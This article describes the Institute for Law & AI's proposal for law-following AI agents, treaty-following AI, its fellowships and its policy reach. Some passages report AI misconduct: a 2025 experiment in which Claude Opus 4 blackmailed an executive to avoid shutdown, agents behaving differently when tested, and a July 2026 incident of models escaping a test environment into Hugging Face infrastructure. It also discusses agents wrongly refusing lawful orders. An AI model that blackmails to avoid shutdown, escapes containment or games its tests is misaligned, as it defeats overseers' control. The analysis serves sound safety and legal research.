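In one of the article's examples, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill the opposing candidate. The agents learn that the candidate will cross a bridge in Michigan in a self-driving bus. They hack the bus, steer it off the bridge, and disguise the attack as the work of foreign hackers.

The proposal would change what happens as follows:

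1. Before the military could use the agents, a test would have to show that they reliably refuse illegal orders.
2. When the order arrived, the agents would work out which laws apply. Military law forbids murder, and the law of war forbids attacks on civilians.
3. They would keep the legality of the killing separate from the question of whether anyone could punish the president. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for using their exclusive constitutional powers. Even if that covers this order, the order is still unlawful, and a human soldier would have to disobey it.
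4. The agents would refuse.

Refusal would not save the candidate if the president could switch to agents without the constraint, so the article suggests further safeguards. Courts could cancel government decisions made by AI henchmen. Government agents could refuse to deal with any agent that lacked an ID showing that it had passed the test, and chipmakers could design chips that run only certified agents. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), a shorter version for general readers, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan also emphasize checking agents before giving them government power.

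This order is an easy case because no honest reading of the law permits it. A harder case would arise if government lawyers first wrote a secret opinion declaring the candidate an enemy combatant. The president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. If the agents had to accept every such opinion, the president could escape the constraint by ordering one. If they could reject it, software would be overruling an elected president on what the law means. O'Keefe and his coauthors list this conflict as an open question. One partial answer is to let agents reject an official interpretation only when it is plainly wrong, which would still stop the killing but leave many less obvious abuses to the courts.

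A careful president could also split the plan among several agents. One might look up the candidate's schedule while another searches for security flaws in self-driving buses, and each request would look lawful. To refuse, the agents would need to know why the president wanted the information, or share what they knew with each other.

The authors consider delay perhaps the most significant objection to their proposal. Testing agents before deployment could slow the government's adoption of AI, while foreign competitors might move ahead without such tests. The authors expect careful design can solve this problem but have not yet worked out how.

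### How an agent could owe legal duties

A legal person, such as a human being or a company, has both rights and duties. O'Keefe and his coauthors propose a new category, the "legal actor", which has duties but need not have rights. The law already separates rights from duties when it protects young children or people in comas without expecting them to obey it as competent adults must. Duties without rights are much rarer, and the clearest precedent is American slavery, which the authors mention for completeness and reject as a model.

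They would give duties to an AI agent and not to other tools because the agent can read a law and change what it does. Nobody blames an ordinary knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could recognize a murder and retract its own blade, the law might reasonably require it to do so.

Many crimes also depend on what a person knew or intended, and philosophers disagree about whether AI has mental states. A court could infer what an agent "knew" from the information it had received, and what it "intended" from its instructions or from the reasoning that many models write out before they act. That reasoning is useful but imperfect evidence, because it may not show what led to the action. A legislature could instead write offenses for AI agents without any mental element. For example, an agent would commit fraud if it made a false statement to obtain someone's property and a reasonable person with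 the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. This seems the better approach for most purposes, because the aim is to prevent harm, not to decide how much blame the agent deserves.

Some scholars at the workshop worried that calling agents legal actors would distract from the companies that make them. The article responds that developers and users would have their own duty to make sure their agents obey the law. The proposal depends on this duty because agents own nothing and do not fear prison, so a legislature that imposed duties only on them would have nobody to punish.

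Others objected that a court could not fairly judge whether an agent had violated a duty without giving it some rights, such as a lawyer and an appeal. In the proceedings, O'Keefe, Winter and their co-authors accepted this objection but thought that agents could still have far fewer rights than people. The law professor Peter Salib wanted to go further and let agents own property, so that agents whose goals differ from ours would have a reason to trade with people instead of fighting them. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) found the idea of agents with legal duties but not full legal personhood less strange than it sounds, because some legal systems already recognize entities that are not full legal persons.

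### Which laws, and how strictly

O'Keefe and his coauthors want AI agents to follow some laws but not all. They care most about the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and the basic rules on negligence and other civil wrongs, and much less about jaywalking. They think the case for requiring agents to obey the law is strongest when the agents exercise government power, and they are unsure when the requirement should apply to private agents.

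An AI agent must decide what a law means. If it relies on its own reading, it may reach an eccentric conclusion and act on it in thousands of cases. It could instead predict how a court would rule, which would leave the final say with human judges. However, it would have to exclude some routes to a favorable outcome, such as bribing the judge or persuading the president to grant a pardon. Prediction would also help little with rules on the executive branch that almost never reach a court.

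Relying on courts also carries a risk, because one district judge's mistake could change the behavior of every AI agent in the country. The paper suggests having a panel of judges, chosen at random from different districts, hear such cases first.

Judges disagree about whether to follow a law's exact words or its purpose. If a town bans vehicles from its park, an AI agent that follows the words may refuse to send an ambulance there, while one that follows the purpose will send it but may also interpret a law's purpose to excuse almost anything its principal wants. A developer has to choose one approach or a mixture, and that choice will affect far more decisions than any one judge's philosophy does.

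The article pays little attention to conflicts between legal systems and assumes for simplicity that its examples take place under US law. Suppose an American court orders a company to hand over customer emails stored in Germany, but European privacy law forbids the transfer. Whatever the company's AI agent does, it breaks one of the two laws. A human lawyer might ask the court for a narrower order. An agent could refer the problem to a lawyer, as the article recommends for some hard questions, but it would be much less useful if it had to do so every day.

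Unjust laws are a deeper problem. The argument that law is a legitimate constraint depends on democracy, so it gives little support to law-following agents under a dictatorship. Such agents might enforce a ban on criticizing the government more faithfully than human police would. Even in a democracy, disobedience can improve the law. In 1960, Black students in the American South sat at segregated lunch counters and refused to leave, and the police arrested many of them. An agent that refused to help plan those protests would have helped preserve segregation.

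The authors accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop, and say that agents may need moral constraints besides the law. That is sensible, but developers would again have to decide whose morals to choose, which law-following was partly meant to avoid.

People often dislike strict enforcement even of laws they support. Zurich, for example, scrapped a speed camera after it had produced millions in fines. Legislators write some rules assuming that officials will not always enforce them, so AI agents that always complied could make those rules much harsher than anyone intended. An overly cautious autonomous weapon could also endanger the soldiers relying on it by wrongly refusing to attack a lawful target. The laws of war make such mistakes likely because they require an attacker to weigh the expected military advantage against the harm to civilians, which no formula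 can do.

Existing law may also permit too much. Other researchers working on what they call "legal alignment" point out that some acts are harmless when a person does them but harmful when AI does them at great speed or scale. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) gives the example of large numbers of AI agents learning to get around market-manipulation safeguards that regulators designed for human traders. O'Keefe and his coauthors agree that agents will probably need some new laws. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) also warns against assuming that the legal order will adapt to superintelligence by itself.

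### Whether AI systems know the law and obey it

Knowledge of the law is becoming less of an obstacle. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82 percent of the time in 2023. Language models were worse at recalling the rules, getting 59 percent right. GPT-5 later scored almost 20 percentage points higher on the benchmark than GPT-3.5. On law school exams, the model behind ChatGPT earned no better than a B in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025.

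There is less evidence that models will act on their legal knowledge. OpenAI's published rules require its models to comply with applicable laws, and Anthropic has trained Claude to avoid helping with illegal activity. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4.5 in early 2025, the model refused between 85 and 99 percent of forbidden requests, depending on the test, and complied with between 71 and 85 percent of acceptable ones. These tests covered OpenAI's content rules, not obedience to law during a long task, so they are only indirect evidence. An agent that refused 99 percent of illegal orders would still carry out 10,000 of every million. An agent that refused 15 percent or more of lawful orders would also be very frustrating for a government to use.

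Hernandez Delgado mainly objects that an agent may appear to obey the law during a test but break it once supervision weakens. As evidence, the paper cites experiments in which agents deceived or blackmailed people without being told to. In one of these, from 2025, Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email. The messages revealed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96 percent of trials.

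The scenario was artificial and left the model few other ways to avoid being shut down, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, and models have changed a great deal since. The result is still direct evidence for the article's claim that agents will not necessarily follow the law by default. It also weakens the case for the article's remedy, because a certificate issued before deployment means little if an agent behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. O'Keefe and his coauthors acknowledge that current training methods offer no strong guarantee. Hernandez Delgado would add tests to catch agents that only pretend to comply, and would keep monitoring agents after deployment.

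Researchers have also begun to study what makes an agent more or less likely to comply. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) examines the effects of framing, context and social signals. If these strongly affect compliance, a regulator would have to test an agent in many settings before trusting it.

### Treaty-following AI

Maas and Olasunkanmi extend the idea to governments in *Treaty-Following AI*. A treaty-following agent would carry out its government's instructions unless they violated a particular treaty. Governments would write treaties for this purpose and design the agents they deploy to follow them.

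Suppose two rival countries agree not to use AI agents to attack each other's power grids, but each fears that the other will cheat. Checking would normally require each to watch how the other uses its agents, which could expose military secrets. If both countries could confirm that the agents would refuse to attack a power grid, neither would need to monitor every operation. The agents would also refuse to help a later leader break the agreement. The same method might make it easier to trust a leading AI country's promise to share the technology's benefits with others.

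Maas and Olasunkanmi would hold countries responsible for what their treaty-following agents do, by interpreting the existing international rules on state responsibility to cover the agents' actions. The agents would not be legal actors with duties of their own. They could interpret a treaty by applying the general rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or the parties could agree on special rules and a body to settle disputes.

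The scheme's main weakness is that it replaces one inspection problem with another. A country would have to check that its rival's agents follow the treaty, and that the agents it inspected are the ones in use. This could require access to military systems that are as secret as the operations. Agents are also harder to count than missiles, because a government can copy software in minutes and keep a second set of agents without the constraint. It could also have human hackers attack the power grid.

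The agreement could be unfair even if nobody cheated, because each country would train or configure its own agents, and those agents might interpret ambiguous clauses in their own government's favor. A country whose agents applied the treaty more strictly would be at a disadvantage. Maas and Olasunkanmi say their case depends on overcoming technical, legal and political hurdles. Until governments can reliably inspect each other's agents, the idea is more useful as a research goal than as a basis for arms control.

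### Related proposals

Chips for Peace, which O'Keefe published in Lawfare in July 2024, proposes that the United States and its allies regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with other countries, and restrict exports of advanced chips so that countries outside the agreement cannot undercut it. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology. O'Keefe's proposal relies on the chip restrictions, which would become less effective if developers learned to train advanced models with fewer chips.

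In their work on automated compliance, O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier argue that AI will make regulation cheaper by doing much of the testing, monitoring and paperwork it requires. A legislature worried about burdening companies too early could pass a law that takes effect only when AI can do most of this work. Small companies would benefit most, since they find compliance hardest to afford. But AI might develop a dangerous capability before compliance becomes cheap, so the legislature would also need a way to bring the law into force early. A developer might also have a model write the safety report on itself, which would give the public little reassurance.

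Rozenshtein's "Unitary Artificial Executive" warns that AI could increase presidential power. Under the unitary executive theory, the president controls the whole executive branch. In practice, one person cannot supervise more than two million civilian employees, some of whom delay or resist orders they dislike. AI agents could carry out the president's wishes throughout the government at once. Law-following agents would refuse clearly illegal orders but carry out lawful ones that human employees might have delayed or questioned. If the Supreme Court adopted a strong version of the theory, it might also rule that Congress cannot require the president's agents to disobey the president's reading of the law.

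## Fellowships, events and ties to law schools

LawAI also trains lawyers and scholars from outside its staff. It has run research fellowships since 2020, when six fellows could study almost any long-term problem. It now offers three specialized fellowship tracks and holds several conferences a year, all about AI.

### The first fellowships and the 2022 Summer Institute

The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) chose six fellows from 72 applicants in 2020 and 15 from 148 in 2021. Most were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers. Fellows spent eight to ten weeks on a research project under a more senior researcher, usually on a topic they had proposed. In 2021 the topics included lawsuits to reduce existential risk, competition law for AI and legal responses to extreme climate change. LPP later decided to have future fellows choose topics from a list it would draw up with partner organizations,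 hoping this would make officials more likely to use the results.

In 2022 LPP tried a shorter program for a wider audience, a Summer Institute that brought 35 law and policy students and recent graduates from 18 countries to Oxford for a week of talks, debates and career planning. LPP wanted to reach people who knew little about its ideas, and 402 of the 473 applicants (85 percent) had little or no previous exposure to longtermism.

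However, only 14 of the 402 applicants who were new to longtermism got in (3.5 percent), compared with 21 of the 71 who already knew about it (30 percent). Most of the places therefore went to people who already knew the subject, possibly because they wrote better applications.

LPP had the equivalent of 1.1 full-time staff for all its events that year. Funding for the Summer Institute became available only in late April, less than five months before the event. Afterward, LPP paused its other outreach because it had too few staff.

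By 2024 the fellowship covered only AI. LawAI offered $10,000 for 8 to 12 weeks of remote research and suggested topics similar to those on its own agenda, including liability for harm that AI causes, the existing powers of US agencies, and the effect of the First Amendment on proposed AI rules.

### What fellows do now

LawAI runs a summer fellowship in each of its three research areas. The terms for 2027, when each will last ten weeks, are as follows:

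| Track | Location | Weekly pay | Payment for relocating | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Washington, DC | $2,000 | $10,000 | Formal study of US law or comparable experience |
| EU Law | Cambridge, England | £1,000 | £7,000 | Legal training or research; EU experience is optional |
| Legal Frontiers | Mostly remote | $1,800 in the US, £1,000 in the UK or EU | Sometimes available | Usually law, with exceptions for fields such as economics and computer science |

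A fellow who moves to Washington will receive $30,000 in all, three times the 2024 stipend. The largest American law firms still pay their summer associates more, at over $4,000 a week.

Each fellow works with a mentor from the research staff or the institute's outside affiliates. Fellows in the US track can choose between one long project, such as a law review article, and shorter pieces of research for several staff projects. They may also help advise policymakers. Fellows work full-time, present their research and comment on one another's drafts.

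The Legal Frontiers track also takes some people from outside law. Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, used the fellowship to study AI agents whose goals conflict with human goals. In Thompson's model, such agents may still behave normally because they have limited budgets and governments can punish them. If that is right, good institutions can partly make up for imperfect alignment. LawAI requires applicants who propose technical research to find their own technical supervisor, which limits how much of this work the track can support.

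Candidates for the US track spend about 20 minutes filling in a form, record answers to interview questions, and finally have a 45-minute conversation with a researcher. LawAI may use AI tools to help review applications for the EU track, but a staff member makes every decision.

The recorded interview covers the applicant's views on AI development and what it means for society. This is a reasonable subject for a job in AI policy, but it also lets LawAI favor people who already expect AI to transform society and who might have entered the field anyway.

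In January 2026 LawAI began its first winter fellowship, which was mostly remote and lasted 8 to 12 weeks. LawAI's *Winter Research Fellowship* promised one paid week in person and let fellows choose what to produce, such as an article or a policy brief.

### How many people apply

LawAI reported two growth figures for 2025 and called both of them increases, although it calculated them differently. It received 638 applications in 2024. In 2025 it received 6,089 for all its seasonal fellowships, including 4,971 for the summer program. These numbers give three ratios:

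All fellowships, 2025 total ÷ 2024 total: 6,089 ÷ 638 = 9.5

Summer fellowship, 2025 total ÷ 2024 total: 4,971 ÷ 638 = 7.8

Summer fellowship, additional applications ÷ 2024 total: (4,971 − 638) ÷ 638 = 6.8

LawAI's "9.5×" is the first ratio, and its "6.8x increase" is almost certainly the third. If 6.8 were a simple ratio of totals, the summer program would have had about 731 applications in 2024, more than LawAI reported for the whole year.

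The 9.5 figure also compares two programs with one, because the winter fellowship was new. LawAI's *Winter Research Fellowship (US Law & Policy)* lists October 12, 2025, as the deadline. The winter fellowship probably accounts for the other 1,118 applications, so 7.8 is the best measure of growth in demand for the same program.

The number of people interested may have grown less than that. LawAI now requires a separate application for each track, so one person can be counted three times, whereas in 2024 it advertised a single fellowship for US, EU and international questions. The program also became more attractive, with a stipend 50 percent higher than before, and easier to find. Ogar (2024) advertised the US track in *Institute for Law & AI’s Summer Research Fellowship 2025 (Stipend of $15,000)* on Opportunity Desk, a site that lists opportunities for readers worldwide. An application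 that takes 20 minutes also attracts many people with little chance of success.

LawAI's report for 2025 does not give the number of fellows it accepted. According to its accounts, it spent about $1.5 million on everything other than staff, including fellows' pay. That whole amount would have paid for 98 fellows at the US stipend of $15,000. LawAI therefore probably took fewer than 100 summer fellows, or less than 2 percent of the number of applications. LPP had accepted 8 percent of applicants in 2020 and 10 percent in 2021.

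LawAI offered its summer 2026 research fellows $1,500 to $2,400 a week, or the equivalent in pounds or euros, according to its *2026 Summer Research Fellowship*. Its *Seasonal Fellowships* groups that year's summer and winter fellows by track. Application totals for 2026 would normally appear in the next annual report.

### Conferences and workshops

The institute also holds events that last two to five days. In 2025, three of these events had more than 200 participants in total. The Summer Institute on Law and AI, in Virginia, covered subjects such as liability, insurance and export controls, and its speakers included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The Cambridge Forum on Law and AI covered EU law and gave participants time to present unfinished papers.

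More than forty scholars attended the third event, the Workshop on Law-Following AI, in Cambridge that August. It was closer to an academic research meeting, intended to make progress on open questions about the proposal. LawAI's proceedings record objections as well as support. LawAI held the workshop again in 2026 and planned a summer school on the same subject for early-career scholars.

The Virginia event, LawAI's *Summer Institute on Law and AI 2026*, has the same format as the 2022 Oxford program but a different audience. The Oxford participants came from five continents and studied pandemics and climate change as well as AI. The Virginia event offered about 90 places to American lawyers, law students and academics, and LawAI paid for eligible travel, meals and accommodation. The narrower audience fits the institute's shift toward US law, but it means that fewer lawyers from countries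 without a large AI industry can take part.

### Ties to law schools

LawAI has many connections to universities, and most are posts that individuals hold. Few are agreements with a university, and even fewer are agreements with a law school.

LPP began at Harvard Law School but never became part of it. In its report for 2022, LPP listed team members' affiliations with Harvard, MIT, New York University, Oxford, Cambridge and several other institutions. These affiliations show where team members worked or studied, and do not mean the universities endorsed LPP's research.

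The same is true of the professors who work with LawAI today. Peter Salib, Alan Rozenshtein and Gabriel Weil are visiting or non-resident fellows who also teach at American law schools. Eight of the 12 research affiliates have posts in law faculties, including those at Fordham, Alabama, Texas and the Hebrew University. These professors can tell students about LawAI, mentor its fellows and write papers with its staff, but they cannot commit their schools to anything.

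Winter's professorship is at an interdisciplinary AI research center, not a law school. The University of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity lists the post under the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. *Dr Christoph Winter*, a profile from the university's Centre for Science and Policy, gives the same affiliation.

The Leverhulme Centre is also the institute's clearest institutional partner. The centre and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, supported the 2025 workshop. The centre is LawAI's partner on the commentary on EU rules for general-purpose AI, according to LawAI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026). The commentary explains the rules one provision at a time and sets out the strongest arguments for each plausible reading. Contributors who prefer one reading must say so. Publication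 began in April 2026 with the chapter that contains the main duties for developers of general-purpose models.

Winter is the commentary's general editor, directs LawAI and works at the Leverhulme Centre. The partnership between the two organizations might not last if Winter left either one. It also does not mean that Cambridge's law faculty has approved the commentary.

LPP's ties to universities were even less formal at its earlier events in Hamburg and Oxford. LPP described its 2022 conference on longtermism as a joint event with the University of Hamburg, but its partner was Amal Sethi, a former LPP fellow who worked at the university. In Oxford, LPP organized a workshop with the Global Priorities Institute, a university research center for philosophers and economists.

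The law-school center that the founders had considered in 2020 never opened. A center would have had regular access to students and more standing with other academics. But a university might have wanted a say in the center's hiring and in which gifts it accepted, and LPP would have found it harder to change direction as quickly as it did in 2023.

In 2026 LawAI advertised its first Law & AI Academic Fellowship, a two-year post paying $130,000 a year for people who want to become law professors in the United States. Candidates for those jobs often spend a year or two in a temporary post at a law school, writing the articles that hiring committees will read, and LawAI presents its fellowship as an alternative. Its fellows do not have to teach, which gives them more time to write, but they may lack the teaching experience that a hiring committee wants. LawAI can help them look for teaching work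 but does not guarantee it.

LawAI pays its fellows but promises that they will choose their own research questions, reach their own conclusions, publish without its approval and be free to criticize it or its funders. Outside donors may not influence the research or the choice of fellows, although LawAI discloses that employees who have donated may take part in hiring. These are strong protections for scholars once they are hired, but they do less to ensure a range of views among the fellows, because LawAI favors candidates whose research can address changes as large as the Industrial Revolution. A scholar who thinks AI will be an ordinary technology is therefore less likely to be hired.

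### Whether the programs change careers

Participants have rated the programs highly. The six fellows of 2020 gave an average of 7 out of 7 when LPP asked whether they would recommend the fellowship to an interested peer. On a similar question, the 2022 Summer Institute scored 9.1 out of 10, and the EU fellowship scored 9.6 in 2025. LawAI's report for 2025 gives no score for the other two tracks. These ratings are useful for improving a program, but they don't measure whether ten weeks at LawAI changed which job someone took.

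Four months after the Summer Institute, LPP asked participants what had changed. One had turned down a corporate law firm and was looking for policy work, and another had started a working group on law and AI. But LPP asked only about positive outcomes and published only some of the answers. It also acknowledged that it had been unable to follow up closely with participants and other applicants.

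Two of the 15 fellows from 2021, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, later joined LPP as full-time researchers. Cecil Abungu, a fellow in 2020, went on to start a fellowship in Nairobi for African students. LawAI's current staff includes former fellows from its US and EU tracks. Other former fellows have taken jobs at AI companies and in government.

It is much harder to tell what they would have done without the fellowship. Maas had already written about AI governance before becoming a fellow, and LPP's first agenda cited some of that work. Madalina Nicolai, a former EU fellow who now works at LawAI, had already worked on EU digital policy and held a fellowship at another AI think tank. The program may have helped both of them, but it did not bring either into the field. Janna Tay's move from private legal practice to LawAI looks more like a real change of career. Tay's job there included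 helping to write the article on law-following AI, and Tay credits the institute with making the move possible.

LawAI could compare its fellows with the finalists it narrowly rejected by checking how many in each group were working on AI law two years later. This would help separate the fellowship's effect from LawAI's skill at choosing people. If, hypothetically, ten of 20 fellows and eight of 20 similar finalists were doing such work, the fellowship would probably have changed only about two careers rather than ten. LawAI could get better evidence by choosing fellows at random from finalists it considered equally good. With thousands of applications, it should have enough strong candidates to do this without lowering its standards.

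LPP and LawAI have published outcomes only for participants. Those outcomes show that the programs find capable people and sometimes give them a first job in the field, which helps an institute that had trouble hiring in 2022. LawAI can judge someone much better after working with them for ten weeks than after a 45-minute interview. There is much weaker evidence that the programs increase the total number of lawyers working on AI.

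The effect on research is easier to trace. Eight months after the Hamburg conference, one participant reported that two short pieces written for its online symposium had become full papers. Another team had used the feedback it received in a paper that a journal then accepted. The researchers might have finished these papers without the conference.

### The Vista Institute and the Center for Law & AI Risk

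The Vista Institute for AI Policy, which Open Philanthropy describes as an academic field-building organization, draws most of its fellows from its own courses and its AI Law and Policy Workshop, according to the grant directory Granted AI. Fellows receive grants for independent research or work as research assistants. Vista can therefore see how most of them think and work before it pays them. LawAI's open call reaches many more people, but its staff must reject nearly all applicants based on a short form and perhaps a recorded interview.

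The Center for Law & AI Risk, which Salib helps to run, focuses on people who already teach law. Professors can influence a field for decades through their students and articles, but many have little reason to take up a new subject unless good journals will publish work on it. Salib, Yonathan Arbel and Kevin Frazier sought money for a law review symposium on AI safety in Manifund's *Funding a consortium of legal scholars and academics doing AI safety*. They thought the main risk was that no leading law review would want the symposium, in which case they might spend the money on a prize competition.

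Interest among law professors was growing by then. In August 2023, more than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists met in San Francisco to discuss how law could reduce large-scale risks from AI. An article in Lawfare afterward proposed AI safety law as a field of scholarship. Arbel and Frazier are now research affiliates of LawAI, and Salib is a visiting senior fellow. The two organizations reach people at different stages of their careers, but a student who seeks advice from both may talk to the same professors.

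## How far the work reached officials and their staff

LawAI's legal analysis can change the law only if officials or their staff use it, and they can use it to very different degrees:

1. An official receives the work, for example by reading a memo or attending a briefing.
2. An official cites it in a public document.
3. An official uses its words, or an unusual idea from it, in a bill, rule or report.
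4. An official decides differently because of it.

Each level needs different evidence, such as an invitation, which can prove a briefing, or a footnote, which can prove a citation. To show that an official borrowed wording, an outsider has to compare drafts from before and after the advice. A changed decision is the hardest to prove because nobody can observe what the official would have done otherwise. Officials can also skip levels; for example, a senator might change a vote after a ten-minute conversation without ever citing anyone.

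A British research group's work on a data protection bill shows how outsiders can check whether research reached politicians. The group gave evidence on the bill to a House of Commons committee in 2023. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Law & Policy*, members mentioned the group more than a dozen times in debates on the bill, and Labour's front bench proposed several amendments on biometrics that the group had drafted. The amendments failed, as the group had expected. Parliament publishes its debates and amendments, so anyone can compare the wording.

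LawAI's report for 2025 does not name any bill that uses its wording. Nearly all the public evidence of its reach shows only that officials received its advice, and much of that evidence comes from LawAI:

| Evidence | Level | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings of congressional staff on the 2025 moratorium | Received | LawAI |
| Consulting for state and federal legislatures | Received | LawAI; tax data show income but no clients |
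| Comments to California's experts | Received | LawAI; the experts named no commenters |
| Arnold's seat on a federal panel about AI and privacy | Received | LawAI; the agency confirms that it held the panel |
| Winter's advice on the EU's Code of Practice | Received | LawAI |
| Winter's appearance before a European Parliament committee | Received | LawAI, with a link to Parliament's recording |
| An affiliate's article in testimony to Congress | Cited, but by a witness | The testimony |

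### Citations in American documents

LawAI sent three sets of comments to the experts who advised California's governor, and later said it was "satisfied with the content" of their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. None of the 145 works in the report's reference list is a LawAI publication.

The experts accepted the idea of using a compute threshold only as an initial filter, which LawAI had defended, but they credited it to four other works. One was a paper by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler that LawAI did not publish. Heim had also coauthored LawAI's paper on compute thresholds, and Koessler had written for LPP about the rights of future generations.

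The report also cites the doctoral thesis of Jade Leung, a former LPP board member, and a paper on reporting by frontier developers that Noam Kolt, a LawAI research affiliate, wrote with several colleagues. Peter Salib, now a visiting senior fellow at LawAI, reviewed the draft, and the report lists him under the University of Houston.

The effect of LawAI's comments is harder to trace, because the experts received more than 60 submissions and had promised not to attribute any of them. Many commenters, including LawAI, wanted thresholds that could change over time. In the final version, the experts put more emphasis on updating thresholds and added a reference to protecting whistleblowers who are not employees. LawAI had commented on both subjects and may have contributed to these changes, but so may dozens of other commenters. LawAI also commented on liability and insurance, which the experts'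 summary of their changes does not mention.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for a hearing that May, referred members to the experts' draft for a discussion of how to define frontier models. LawAI had published a paper on that question. However, it commented on the draft only after the experts had finished it, so LawAI's suggestions could not have reached legislators through that reference.

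Three web searches that paired the Congressional Research Service (CRS) with LawAI's name or web address found no CRS report that cites the institute. CRS lawyers and analysts write nonpartisan reports for Congress, and the service's list of publications, *Artificial Intelligence*, includes several on subjects close to LawAI's, such as how antitrust law affects cooperation on AI safety.

This is weak evidence that CRS ignores LawAI. A web search can miss a footnote, and a CRS lawyer who learned of a statute from a LawAI memo would normally cite the statute rather than the memo. The searches also did not cover agency dockets, hearing transcripts or the legislature's analyses of SB 53. Those are likely places for a citation, since agencies respond to comments in dockets and legislative staff explain in their analyses where a bill's provisions came from.

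In his 2025 testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, R Street Institute analyst Adam Thierer cited an article by Kevin Frazier, a LawAI research affiliate, about the limits on state AI laws that affect other states. The citation is not a sign of LawAI's influence, because Frazier published the article elsewhere and Thierer was a witness, not an official. Thierer also favors broad federal preemption, which LawAI's Bullock has argued against.

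The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, sought LawAI's expertise directly. LawAI's *Mackenzie Arnold Participates in GAO Panel on AI Privacy Risks* (2026) lists Arnold among 12 specialists GAO brought together in January 2025. Others came from the Commerce Department, the White House science office and Stanford. GAO wanted their help with recommendations to the Office of Management and Budget, which issues guidance to federal agencies.

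Fourteen months later, GAO published the result, *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* (2026). GAO noted that the risks and challenges the panel identified matched its earlier findings. The panel therefore probably did more to confirm GAO's views than to change them, and Arnold was only one of the panel's 12 members.

### Consulting for legislatures

LawAI offers consulting to "select governmental, nonprofit, and corporate clients". For legislatures, it drafts model laws, reviews proposals and briefs staff. It also takes urgent projects. Recent work includes editing state and federal AI bills, writing memos on how to update AI regulations quickly, and explaining to legislative staff what existing statutes allow. LawAI chooses projects that fit its mission and expertise, and does not name its clients.

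LawAI's drafting advice could easily affect the wording of a law. A legislator might ask LawAI to fix a definition and then introduce the corrected bill, but an outsider who sees only that bill cannot tell which words LawAI wrote. Founders Pledge tells donors that LawAI advises policymakers on drafting, but a funder's description is much weaker evidence than a statement from a legislator.

Tax data give a rough idea of how much of this work is paid. Charities report fees for their services as program service revenue. ProPublica lists none for the organization before 2023, $92,650 in 2023, and $151,273 in 2024, an increase of 63 percent in a year. The 2024 amount is slightly more than the roughly $136,000 in pay and benefits for one LawAI research fellow, so paid services were a small part of the institute's work.

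The figure can overstate or understate LawAI's contact with legislatures. It may include fees for work unrelated to legislation, such as research for a company. It leaves out everything LawAI did for free, which may be most of that contact, since staff can ask a think tank for a briefing without having a budget for it. It also doesn't measure how important the work was, and a free phone call that removes a mistake from a bill the day before a vote may matter more than a year of paid research.

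The tax data also do not show who paid the fees. A fee from an AI developer would give LawAI a financial tie to a company affected by the laws it analyzes, while a fee from a state legislature raises few concerns. LawAI accepts corporate clients, so a list of paying clients would help readers judge its advice.

### The limits on lobbying

LawAI is a 501(c)(3) charity, so federal tax law limits how much it can lobby. Lobbying here means trying to influence legislation by contacting legislators and their staff or by urging the public to contact them. A charity may not make lobbying a "substantial part" of its activities. Because that phrase is vague, Congress lets most charities choose a test based on spending. This test limits lobbying spending to 20 percent of the first $500,000 a charity spends on its charitable work, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5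 percent of the rest, up to a total of $1 million.

If LawAI chose this test and all its 2025 spending of $5.1 million counted, its limit would be:

$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + (5% × $3.6 million) = $405,000

It could use up to a quarter of that amount, about $101,000, to urge the public to contact legislators. A charity that spends too much owes a 25 percent tax on the excess, and one that does so regularly can lose its tax exemption.

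Much of LawAI's work probably does not count toward the lobbying limit. The law exempts nonpartisan analysis that sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion, even if it reaches a conclusion about a bill. It also exempts technical advice to a legislative committee that has asked for it in writing. A request from one legislator does not qualify, so privately drafting a bill for a senator would probably count as lobbying if LawAI supported the bill. Comments to an agency about a regulation do not count, because a regulation is not legislation.

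A charity that lobbies reports its lobbying spending on a separate schedule of its tax return, which ProPublica's summary leaves out. Even the full schedule would be a poor measure of influence, because an afternoon with the staff member writing a bill might cost LawAI only a few hundred dollars.

### Advice on the EU's Code of Practice

LawAI's most specific claims about its reach concern Europe. In 2025, Winter gave the European AI Office legal advice while experts were drafting the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The office is the part of the European Commission that oversees the AI Act's rules for such models. LawAI calls his role "unique" but does not say which passages he advised on.

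The Code was published on July 10, 2025, and developers can sign it to show they comply with the act. According to VOV World's *EU pushes for AI standardization with new Code of Practice*, a report from Vietnam's national radio broadcaster, 13 independent experts drafted it. CSET considered the Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. It also thought the chapter might influence expectations in other countries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code.

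An incident in July 2026 shows why the wording of this voluntary chapter can matter. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report "serious incidents", which it defines by harms such as death, disrupted infrastructure and damage to property. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that "property" here seems to mean physical objects, so the act's wording alone might not have required a report. The Code is clearer, because its signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach that their model helped to cause.

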